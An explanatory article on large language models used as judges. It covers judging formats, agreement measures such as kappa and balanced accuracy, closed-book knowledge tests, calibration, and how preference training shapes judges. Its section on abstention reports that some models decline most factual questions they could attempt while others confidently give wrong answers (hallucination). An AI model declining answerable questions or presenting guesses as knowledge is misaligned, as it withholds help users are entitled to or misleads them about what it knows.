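# World knowledge and human-like preferences as the basis for using large language models as judges

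## What an LLM judge does and what is said to qualify it

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or check text, usually text that another model wrote. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots, filter training data, reward models during training and monitor deployed products. For much of this work, LLM judges have replaced human raters, who are slow and expensive, and automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. Counting shared words works tolerably for translation but badly for open questions with many good answers.

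A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces sentences. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece well across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model has learned many facts, because knowing facts about chemistry or French history makes text about those subjects easier to predict.

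Preference training comes later and uses far less data. People compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model's parameters again so that it writes more answers like the ones people chose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form.

### The judging formats

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three ways of putting a case to a judge.

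In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge names the better one or declares a tie. The study's standard prompt calls for a short explanation first and lists the factors to consider: "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Verdicts can change when the order of the answers is reversed, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. The number of comparisons grows quickly as chatbots are added. Twenty chatbots make 190 pairs, which means 380 comparisons for every question when each pair is judged in both orders.

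Single-answer grading needs only twenty calls in that case. The judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, from 1 to 10 in the 2023 version. Because the judge has nothing to compare the answer with, it may give two good answers an 8 even though one is slightly better. Switching to a different judge model is also likely to shift marks more than comparisons.

Reference-guided grading adds to either format a reference answer that the evaluator takes as correct. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used it for quiz questions. Each judge received the question, the accepted short answers and a model's reply, and had to respond with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". Deciding whether the reply means the same as an accepted answer is a smaller task than finding the answer. For mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem alone first, then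 put its solution into the prompt as the reference. The reliability of such a reference depends on how well the judge can solve the problem.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses what these formats have in common as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is whatever else the prompt supplies (criteria, references, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. A judge without search tools can use only x, C and its own parameters. If the verdict depends on a fact that is missing from x and C, that fact has to come from the parameters.

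### The claim

Zheng and colleagues wanted a substitute for the people who rate chat assistants. They thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could be one because such models have often gone through RLHF and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes over 80% of the time, excluding ties, which is evidence that its verdicts resemble people's. The study doesn't show whether RLHF is the reason, because its main judges were all chat models of the same broad kind and it did not compare judges with and without RLHF.

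The reasoning also has a gap, because RLHF rewards a model for writing answers that people like, while a judge has to recognize such answers when another model has written them. Training a model to do the first may well teach it to do the second, but that needs to be shown.

Later statements of the claim are broader. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, credit RLHF and similar advances with bringing models closer to "human values and reasoning processes", which cover much more than preferences between two chatbot replies. They hold that this change allowed models to move from writing text to evaluating it.

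The other half of the claim concerns knowledge. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, trace the idea of LLM judges to the models' general progress, which they credit in part to "substantial prior knowledge" from training text. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, had already built a method on the models' knowledge, after a discouraging pilot. In the pilot, GPT-4 marked answers by LLaMA, a model from Meta, to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. GPT-4 got 18 of 100 verdicts wrong, which they attribute mainly to its not knowing enough about the questions.

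One proposed remedy was to have the judge write the questions. GPT-4 was instructed to stay with subjects it understood thoroughly, wrote 10,000 questions, and then graded other models' answers without reference answers. Human experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of the questions and found them all correct. This is a good result for a judge that chooses its own questions, but weak evidence about one that must grade answers to whatever users ask.

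In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers justify LLM judges and found four recurring assumptions: that the models can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cheap. Human-like preferences are relevant to the first assumption, and world knowledge is relevant to the second.

### What a verdict can be about

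World knowledge means facts about the world that a model can use without seeing a source. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. Preference alignment means how closely a judge's choices between answers match people's choices between the same answers.

People ask LLM judges at least three different questions: which answer people would like better, whether an answer is true, and whether an answer agrees with a given source document. Gu and colleagues reproduce a sample prompt of the third kind: "Is the sentence supported by the article?" If the article contains a mistake, a summary that repeats it is supported even though it is false, and a summary that silently corrects it is unsupported. Judging support therefore requires careful reading, and the judge's own knowledge can even interfere.

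For example, one of the questions that GPT-4 wrote for Bai and colleagues is which international organization publishes the World Economic Outlook report. Suppose one model replies, "The World Bank publishes the World Economic Outlook. Drawing on its economists around the world, the report gives governments and investors a detailed picture of growth, inflation and trade." Another replies, "The IMF." The second answer is right, although the first reads better. The confusion is natural because the World Bank publishes its own forecast, *Global Economic Prospects*.

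If the prompt asks which answer is correct and gives no reference, the judge must have the fact in its parameters, and sensitivity to human taste can't replace it. If the prompt asks which answer people would prefer, the judge has to predict the raters' choices. Raters who know the IMF's report will pick the second answer, while those who don't may well pick the fuller one. So even a verdict about preference draws on knowledge, to the extent that the raters had any or looked the matter up. If the prompt includes the reference answer "International Monetary Fund", the judge only has to match an abbreviation with a name. If the reference is replaced with a newspaper article that wrongly credits the World Bank, and the prompt asks which answer the article supports, the correct verdict is the first answer.

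The standard pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues does not isolate any of these questions. The second answer is more accurate, but the first has more depth and detail, and the prompt gives no weights for these criteria. If a judge picks the first answer, we cannot tell from the verdict alone whether it lacks the fact or has it but gives more weight to detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure.

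"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports results showing that a model's knowledge and the appeal of its answers can differ widely. Several small models took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPT-4 marked their answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. LLaMA-13B, a base model, scored 47.0% on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. A version of the smaller LLaMA-7B, further trained on a large set of chatbot conversations, scored 47.1% and 6.00. Another version, trained on only about 3,000 selected conversations, scored 37.3% and 5.95. Part of the base model's low mark probably reflects a failure to answer as asked. The two conversation-trained versions do not differ in that way, and their marks were almost the same despite a ten-point difference on MMLU, though only a quarter of MT-Bench's questions fall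 in its two knowledge categories.

A similar split appears among judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where answers are labelled by human experts' preferences, and on JudgeBench, where they are labelled by objective correctness. Agreement with the labels was measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B matched the preference labels about equally well, at 0.457 and 0.465. On correctness, GPT-5.4 reached 0.606 and Llama 0.283. JudgeBench includes mathematics and code, so the gap reflects reasoning as well as factual knowledge, but a test of preferences alone would not have shown it.

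### Raw agreement, kappa and balanced accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to overrate, because two raters who pay no attention to the items will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain chance agreement by imagining that two raters each toss a coin, weighted to land on each verdict as often as that rater gives it. Chance agreement is how often the two coins match.

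Suppose that a person and an LLM judge each choose the longer of two answers 80% of the time, and that they agree on 80 of 100 pairs:

| | Judge chose the longer answer | Judge chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose the longer answer | 70 | 10 |
| Person chose the shorter answer | 10 | 10 |

Two coins with that weighting would both land on "longer" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both on "shorter" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone produces 68% agreement. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The bottom row helps explain this low figure, since the judge agreed only half the time when the person preferred the shorter answer.

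Kappa depends on how the verdicts are coded. If the same 100 pairs are recorded as "first answer" and "second answer", with the order shuffled at random, each rater picks the first about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.6. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one excludes the agreement expected from each rater's general habit of picking the longer answer. Norman and colleagues randomized the positions on RewardBench, a set of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. GPT-5.4 had a raw agreement of 94.0% and a kappa of 0.879, almost exactly the kappa that a chance level of 50% implies.

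Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by more than 33 points for every judge, but the two numbers probably describe different sets of items. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues assume a chance level of about one third, at which 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78, well above the 0.48 they set beside it.

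Still, the correction can be large. In the quiz study by Thakur and colleagues, Llama-3 8B, a small open model, agreed with human graders well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 after correction. The study used Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from how often the two raters use each label, on average. Choosing pi over kappa makes little difference in a medical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, where 85% raw agreement becomes 0.69 by kappa and 0.68 by pi. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports an even lower result, an average pairwise kappa of 0.118 among three LLM evaluators. In one category, they agreed on a high percentage of items only because one label was much more common than the others.

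A kappa also has to be compared with something, and the natural comparison is how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge and six annotators decided whether model responses violated a given rubric. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of items (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

Even high agreement does not show what a judge is responding to. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes judges that could not detect the quality they were judging but still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Comparisons with human labels also have their own problems. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers use SummEval, a standard collection of human-rated summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies that checked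 LLM judges against those ratings used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, showed the judge one or two summaries at a time, and in one case gave it no definition of fluency.

Questions about whether a response is true, or agrees with a source, have right answers, so a judge can be scored on how often it gets them right. Plain accuracy is misleading when faults are rare. If 83 of 1,000 responses contain a fault, a judge that never flags anything is right 91.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty responses that the judge flags and the share of sound responses that it does not flag, so this judge scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as chance.

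Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on a set with this proportion of faults. Judge A flagged 76% of the faulty responses and correctly passed 85% of the sound ones, while Judge B flagged 57% and passed 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). The researchers prefer A because they want judges for comparing models. The gap a judge measures between two chatbots' fault rates is the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the share of faulty responses the judge flags minus the share of sound responses it wrongly flags. This factor is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 6 points by A and about 5 by B.

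Collot and colleagues advise against using kappa for this purpose because its correction for chance agreement can push the score toward zero when one class is rare, and because chance agreement is irrelevant when the correct answers are known. Their own measure also involves a choice, which is to weight the two shares equally. Judge A raised 133 false alarms and Judge B raised 69, so someone who has to check every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer B.

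## Closed-book tests of what models know

In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions with no search tool or source document, so a right answer must come from its parameters or a lucky guess. The test's makers set a short correct answer to each question in advance. A second model usually marks each reply by comparing it with that answer.

Petroni and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2019 with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They gave models statements with a word missing, such as a person's birthplace, and checked which word the model predicted for the gap. Their title compares a language model to a database of facts, but a model's wrong answer is harder to interpret than a database's empty result, which shows that the fact is not stored there. A model that gives the wrong birthplace may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it but failed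 to retrieve it from that wording.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a way to tell these cases apart. They built WikiProfile, which has ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and used it to test 13 Google and OpenAI models.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To see whether a model has stored this, the researchers give it the beginning of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and have it continue the sentence. In a variant, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question. To test recall without the article, they use two differently worded questions about who the bassist was and two about which band Paterson formed with the three others. The questions about the band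 are reverse questions, because the article mentions the band before Paterson. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the four questions asked without the article.

Each model did each task eight times. The grade g for a task is the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out the few that the marker could not classify. The definitions are then:

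- A model *encodes* a fact if g > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article.
- A model *knows* a fact if g > 0.5 on all four open questions.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately. When the models first produced intermediate text ("thinking"), as most current models can, the failure rate fell to 11–12%.

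In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, it helped in at most 20% of cases. Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that the intermediate text helps a model retrieve a fact it already holds, much as a person recalls a name by going over the circumstances. They doubt that thinking helps by varying the answers so that some are right by chance, because the models' answers became more consistent. They also doubt that the models work out the answer from other facts, because the questions don't require several steps of reasoning. The evidence fits their explanation but doesn't rule out this last one. As they concede, a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

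Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, given about a hundred words of helpful context, and as unknown if it fails one of four. On encoded facts, GPT-5 without thinking answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions correctly, so a study that used only direct questions would have found a noticeably smaller problem. The strict definition of "known" still seems right for judging, because a judge can't control the wording or direction in which a fact comes up.

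Larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in how many facts they store. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model failed to store fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures grew over the same range, since a model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored.

The most important result for fact-checking concerns long-tail facts, those that appear rarely in training text. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for rarity and compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are:

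| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model could recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones without thinking. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed such gaps to models lacking the capacity to store rare facts. In this test, popular and rare facts differ by 5 points in storage and by 21 points in recall of stored facts. A developer who turns thinking off to make a judge cheaper can expect the largest loss of accuracy on obscure facts.

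### Recognizing an answer that a model cannot produce

Models trained on "A is B" often fail when the question starts from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse, and 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts on the reverse questions than on the direct ones. On the multiple-choice versions, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. So a model that cannot produce "Love and Money" when asked about Paterson may still pick it out of a list that includes Friends Again and Deacon Blue. The link between the two names is stored in the model's parameters, but the model is weak at retrieving it in that direction.

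Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, use the word "recognition" only for this ability to identify the correct fact among alternatives. Recognition is closer than recall to what a judge does, because a judge is given an answer and doesn't have to produce one. If one of two answers credits the *World Economic Outlook* to the World Bank and the other to the IMF, the judge faces something like a two-option multiple-choice question. Tests that require models to produce answers could therefore underestimate the knowledge a judge can draw on.

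But a judge, unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, often isn't shown the right answer. When it grades a single reply, it may see only "the World Bank", with no mention of the correct answer, the IMF. To reject a plausible but wrong name, it may well need to recall the right one. The same is true in a pairwise comparison when both answers are wrong. WikiProfile has no task of this kind, so its results on recognition apply best to pairs with one correct answer. Only tests of judging itself can show how far the ability to answer questions carries over to judging.

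### Harder questions

The high encoding rate also depends on the facts tested. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would encode some of them.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) did the opposite and favoured questions that models get wrong. They cut OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped answers on which sources disagreed. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. The remaining questions include how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season (25) and which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California,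 in 2004 (Travis Barker).

The marker labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. For N questions, a attempts and c correct answers, this comes to

F1 = 2c / (N + a)

A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has an F1 of 120 / 180 = 0.67. If it guesses at the remaining 20 and gets five right, its score falls to 130 / 200 = 0.65, and if it gets ten right, the score rises to 0.70. A guess raises the expected score when its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, a threshold of one in three here, so the penalty for guessing is mild.

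When the test launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported plain accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among late-2026 models, the best results on a comparable test are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of its questions correctly, after the testers had removed those that had become too easy.

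Scores like these can be too high if the questions have leaked into a model's training text. Epoch AI, a research group that ran the benchmark separately, warns in *SimpleQA Verified* that this probably happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publication doesn't seem to have inflated them.

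The questions are obscure by design, so a judge built on Gemini 3 Pro would not necessarily lack 28% of the facts it needs. The share depends on what people ask it to judge, and could be tiny for school history essays but large for biographies of minor sports players.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

Every fixed set of questions is limited to what its makers thought to ask, and cleaning the set doesn't remove this limit. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) connects the limit to availability bias, people's tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind easily. A model can do very well on such a test and still be weak in large areas that the questions don't cover.

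They instead let models choose the subjects. A model first wrote an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked the terms that deserved their own articles. Software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", the model wrote articles on the remaining subjects, and the process repeated. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million articles. Two open models, from Meta and DeepSeek, wrote about 120,000 each. Some smaller runs on single topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

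The researchers then had another model, GPT-4.1-nano, check a sample of the articles. It split each article into up to ten individual claims and compared each claim with a source text, which the researchers had looked up using only the subject's name. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or, if the source didn't settle it, "insufficient". In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, it labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. These figures cover only the 56.7% of sampled subjects that had a Wikipedia article.

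Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a guide to the public website, includes a breakdown by the number of links between an article and the starting point:

| GPT-5-mini's articles | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link away | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 links away | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 links away | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
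| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Not on Wikipedia, checked against other websites | – | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The main difficulty is how to interpret the unsettled claims. Saeed and Razniewski write in one place that outside evidence does not cover the rare knowledge the model has stored, and in another that these claims may be either rare knowledge or plausible invention, and that the evidence does not show which. The second reading is safer. A Wikipedia article on a minor scholar will seldom contradict a false statement about her doctoral supervisor, because it is unlikely to mention the supervisor. The 1.2% is therefore better read as a minimum for false claims than as an estimate of them.

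Some of the unsettled claims are true. For the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and didn't settle the other six, but other websites confirmed five of those. The overall share of true claims is between 68.4% and nearly 99%, and the audit's results don't narrow that range much further.

The researchers put the share of supported claims more than 21 points below scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which leading models score over 90%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the supported share leaves out unsettled claims that may be right, and because choosing among four options is easier than writing an article. The audit does show that the share of claims anyone can confirm drops steeply as subjects become more obscure, which a single benchmark score doesn't show.

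The audit relies on an LLM judge that has a source text to read. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" labels. The judge was less reliable on contradictions. It labelled 33 claims "refuted", while the annotator counted 24.

Such an encyclopedia is also limited as evidence about judging, because GPT-5-mini chose its own subjects, as GPT-4 did in the study by Bai and colleagues, and a judge usually cannot. The three models chose very different subjects, and only 7.3% appeared in all three collections. A model may also know a fact that is missing from its article, since each article is a single attempt.

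### Why Wikipedia facts may flatter the models

Wikipedia is a convenient source of test questions because its facts are documented, but developers are likely to favour it as training text for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their findings may not extend to other material. Even their "rare" facts come from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page. Yet 43% of the subjects GPT-5-mini generated have no Wikipedia page, and Wikipedia has well-known gaps on women and the Global South.

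The filters that make a question set fair can also make it easier. WikiProfile excludes facts that change over time and questions for which a web search found more than one answer. Haas and colleagues dropped about 800 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. Models are less likely to have learned those facts, so dropping the questions should raise scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 54.4 to 55.0, which suggests that this filter made the set only slightly easier.

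Excluding disputed facts may matter more. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages that quality filters usually remove from training text and collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. For 2.4%, it gave no documented account or added a wrong one.

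That last figure may make models' knowledge of rare facts look better than it is, because the questions could be less obscure than the pages they came from. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia backed both answers, and Mother Teresa is well known. A model that leaves out one account also doesn't always lack knowledge. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, which probably explains the second date, and a model that gives only the 26th has given the better answer. When sources really disagree, however, a judge that recalls one account may mark the other as an error. Small models would be the worst choice here, since those with fewer than ten billion parameters gave both accounts on 5.5% of questions on average.

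### Whether models know what they do not know

Gaps in a judge's knowledge would do less damage if the judge could report them. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which is a simple form of judging from memory, and the results were encouraging. Models trained to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before trying it did well on familiar kinds of question, but their predicted probabilities were less reliable on new kinds.

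More recent evaluations mostly look at whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. When Epoch AI gave models only the questions from SimpleQA Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a short instruction telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. A model's accuracy without the instruction therefore reflects its willingness to guess as well as its knowledge.

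AA-Omniscience scores a model by subtracting its percentage of incorrect answers from its percentage of correct ones. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13, and according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder version of the test.

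Most of that improvement could come from knowing more rather than guessing less. If Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of questions and its net score was 67, it was wrong on about 12% and declined or partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and the lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A developer who wants a judge that works from memory needs both accuracy, which measures how often the model has the fact, and the hallucination rate, which measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't.

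Many judging prompts give a model no way to signal that it lacks a fact, even when it can detect this. A judge that works from memory and may reply only "correct" or "incorrect" has to guess in such cases, and the guess looks the same as a verdict based on knowledge. A third option such as "cannot tell" would help only with models that use it when they should, and the range from 2% to 82% on the same questions suggests that developers would have to check this for each model and prompt.

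## Training studies of where human-like preferences come from

When two answers are both correct, knowledge alone does not determine which one people would prefer. Zheng and colleagues credited RLHF with giving models human-like preferences. Training studies can begin to test this claim, because researchers can follow one model through its stages of training, or train several models on the same data while varying one other factor.

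### How preference training works

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a base model to imitate example answers. Lambert illustrates the need for this step with Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with "George W. Bush" and then produced text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling and the calendar. The model could supply the fact, but it did not treat the text as a question to answer and then stop.

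In the second step, people compare answers to the same request, and developers use their choices to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with a small new output layer, which produces a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next word. Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

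The prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. For each human choice, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Developers adjust the model's parameters to minimize the average penalty.

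The formula puts all answers to a request on one scale, which hides some disagreement. A gap of 1 could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of raters always want detail and 27% always want brevity. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases.

In the third step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. If the training worked perfectly, it would produce this result, where β is the strength of the penalty:

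new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose a model writes answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time before RLHF, the reward model scores A 1 point higher, and β is 1. RLHF raises the odds of A against B from 1:4 to 2.7:4, so the model then writes A 40% of the time. It still writes B more often, even though the reward model predicts that most people prefer A. A model's answers after RLHF therefore depend partly on how likely it was to write them before.

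Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the last equation so that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability, plus a constant that cancels out in comparisons. Developers put this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

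Human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert reports that many developers now have an LLM judge compare responses instead. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, consists of ratings by GPT-4. A model trained on such data learns people's preferences indirectly, through the LLM judge, along with any errors that judge makes.

### Learning to write and learning to judge

A reward model learns directly to predict which answers people choose, whereas most LLM judges are chat models that learned to write the answers people prefer. Some developers train language models specifically to judge, but Lambert notes that LLM judges tend to do worse than conventional reward models on reward-model tests.

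DPO illustrates the difference between the two tasks. After DPO, anyone who also has the starting model can score an answer by calculating how much more likely training has made it. A prompted judge instead reads both answers in its prompt and predicts whether the next word is "A" or "B". DPO does not directly adjust that prediction, though it may change it indirectly.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed the same models as both writers and judges. The researchers used two families of open models with seven billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. So that base models could also judge, the researchers ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence about which response was better and compared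 the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word, instead of asking for a written verdict. They averaged the results over both orders of each pair.

Training made the stories more predictable. Their average surprise, calculated from the probabilities that the other family's base model assigned to each successive piece of text, fell by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and by 24–25% for Zephyr. If the judges had changed in the same way, they would have become more likely to pick the more predictable of two stories. The researchers estimated that this probability did not rise by as much as one percentage point for any trained judge. With only ten prompts, they could not rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

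The study also shows that some ability to judge comes before preference training. When one "story" was a real story with its words shuffled, the two base models chose the intact version in 100% and 97% of 60 pairs. When asked which story was more creative, they still chose the intact version in 95% and 88% of pairs, but every trained model failed, choosing it in only 13% to 48%. Zephyr did worst after supervised fine-tuning, when it picked the scrambled text 87% of the time, possibly because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Both model families already failed after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't have started the problem.

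Distinguishing a story from scrambled words is an easy test. When the alternative was a story written for a different prompt, the judges picked the story that matched the prompt only 50–70% of the time. The study also covers only small models, one kind of writing and one trait, and it has no human verdicts on the judged pairs. Still, it is a clear case of training changing models' writing much more than their choices.

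### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it could start with that model's leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. They extended an earlier method in which a reward model scores every item in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In the earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

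To measure this, Christian and colleagues used two word lists from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion words concern relationships (love, family, friendship). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

When scoring words as the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model that simply gave high scores to certain familiar words would have favoured them in both cases. The difference was medium-sized and a matter of degree. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and about 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

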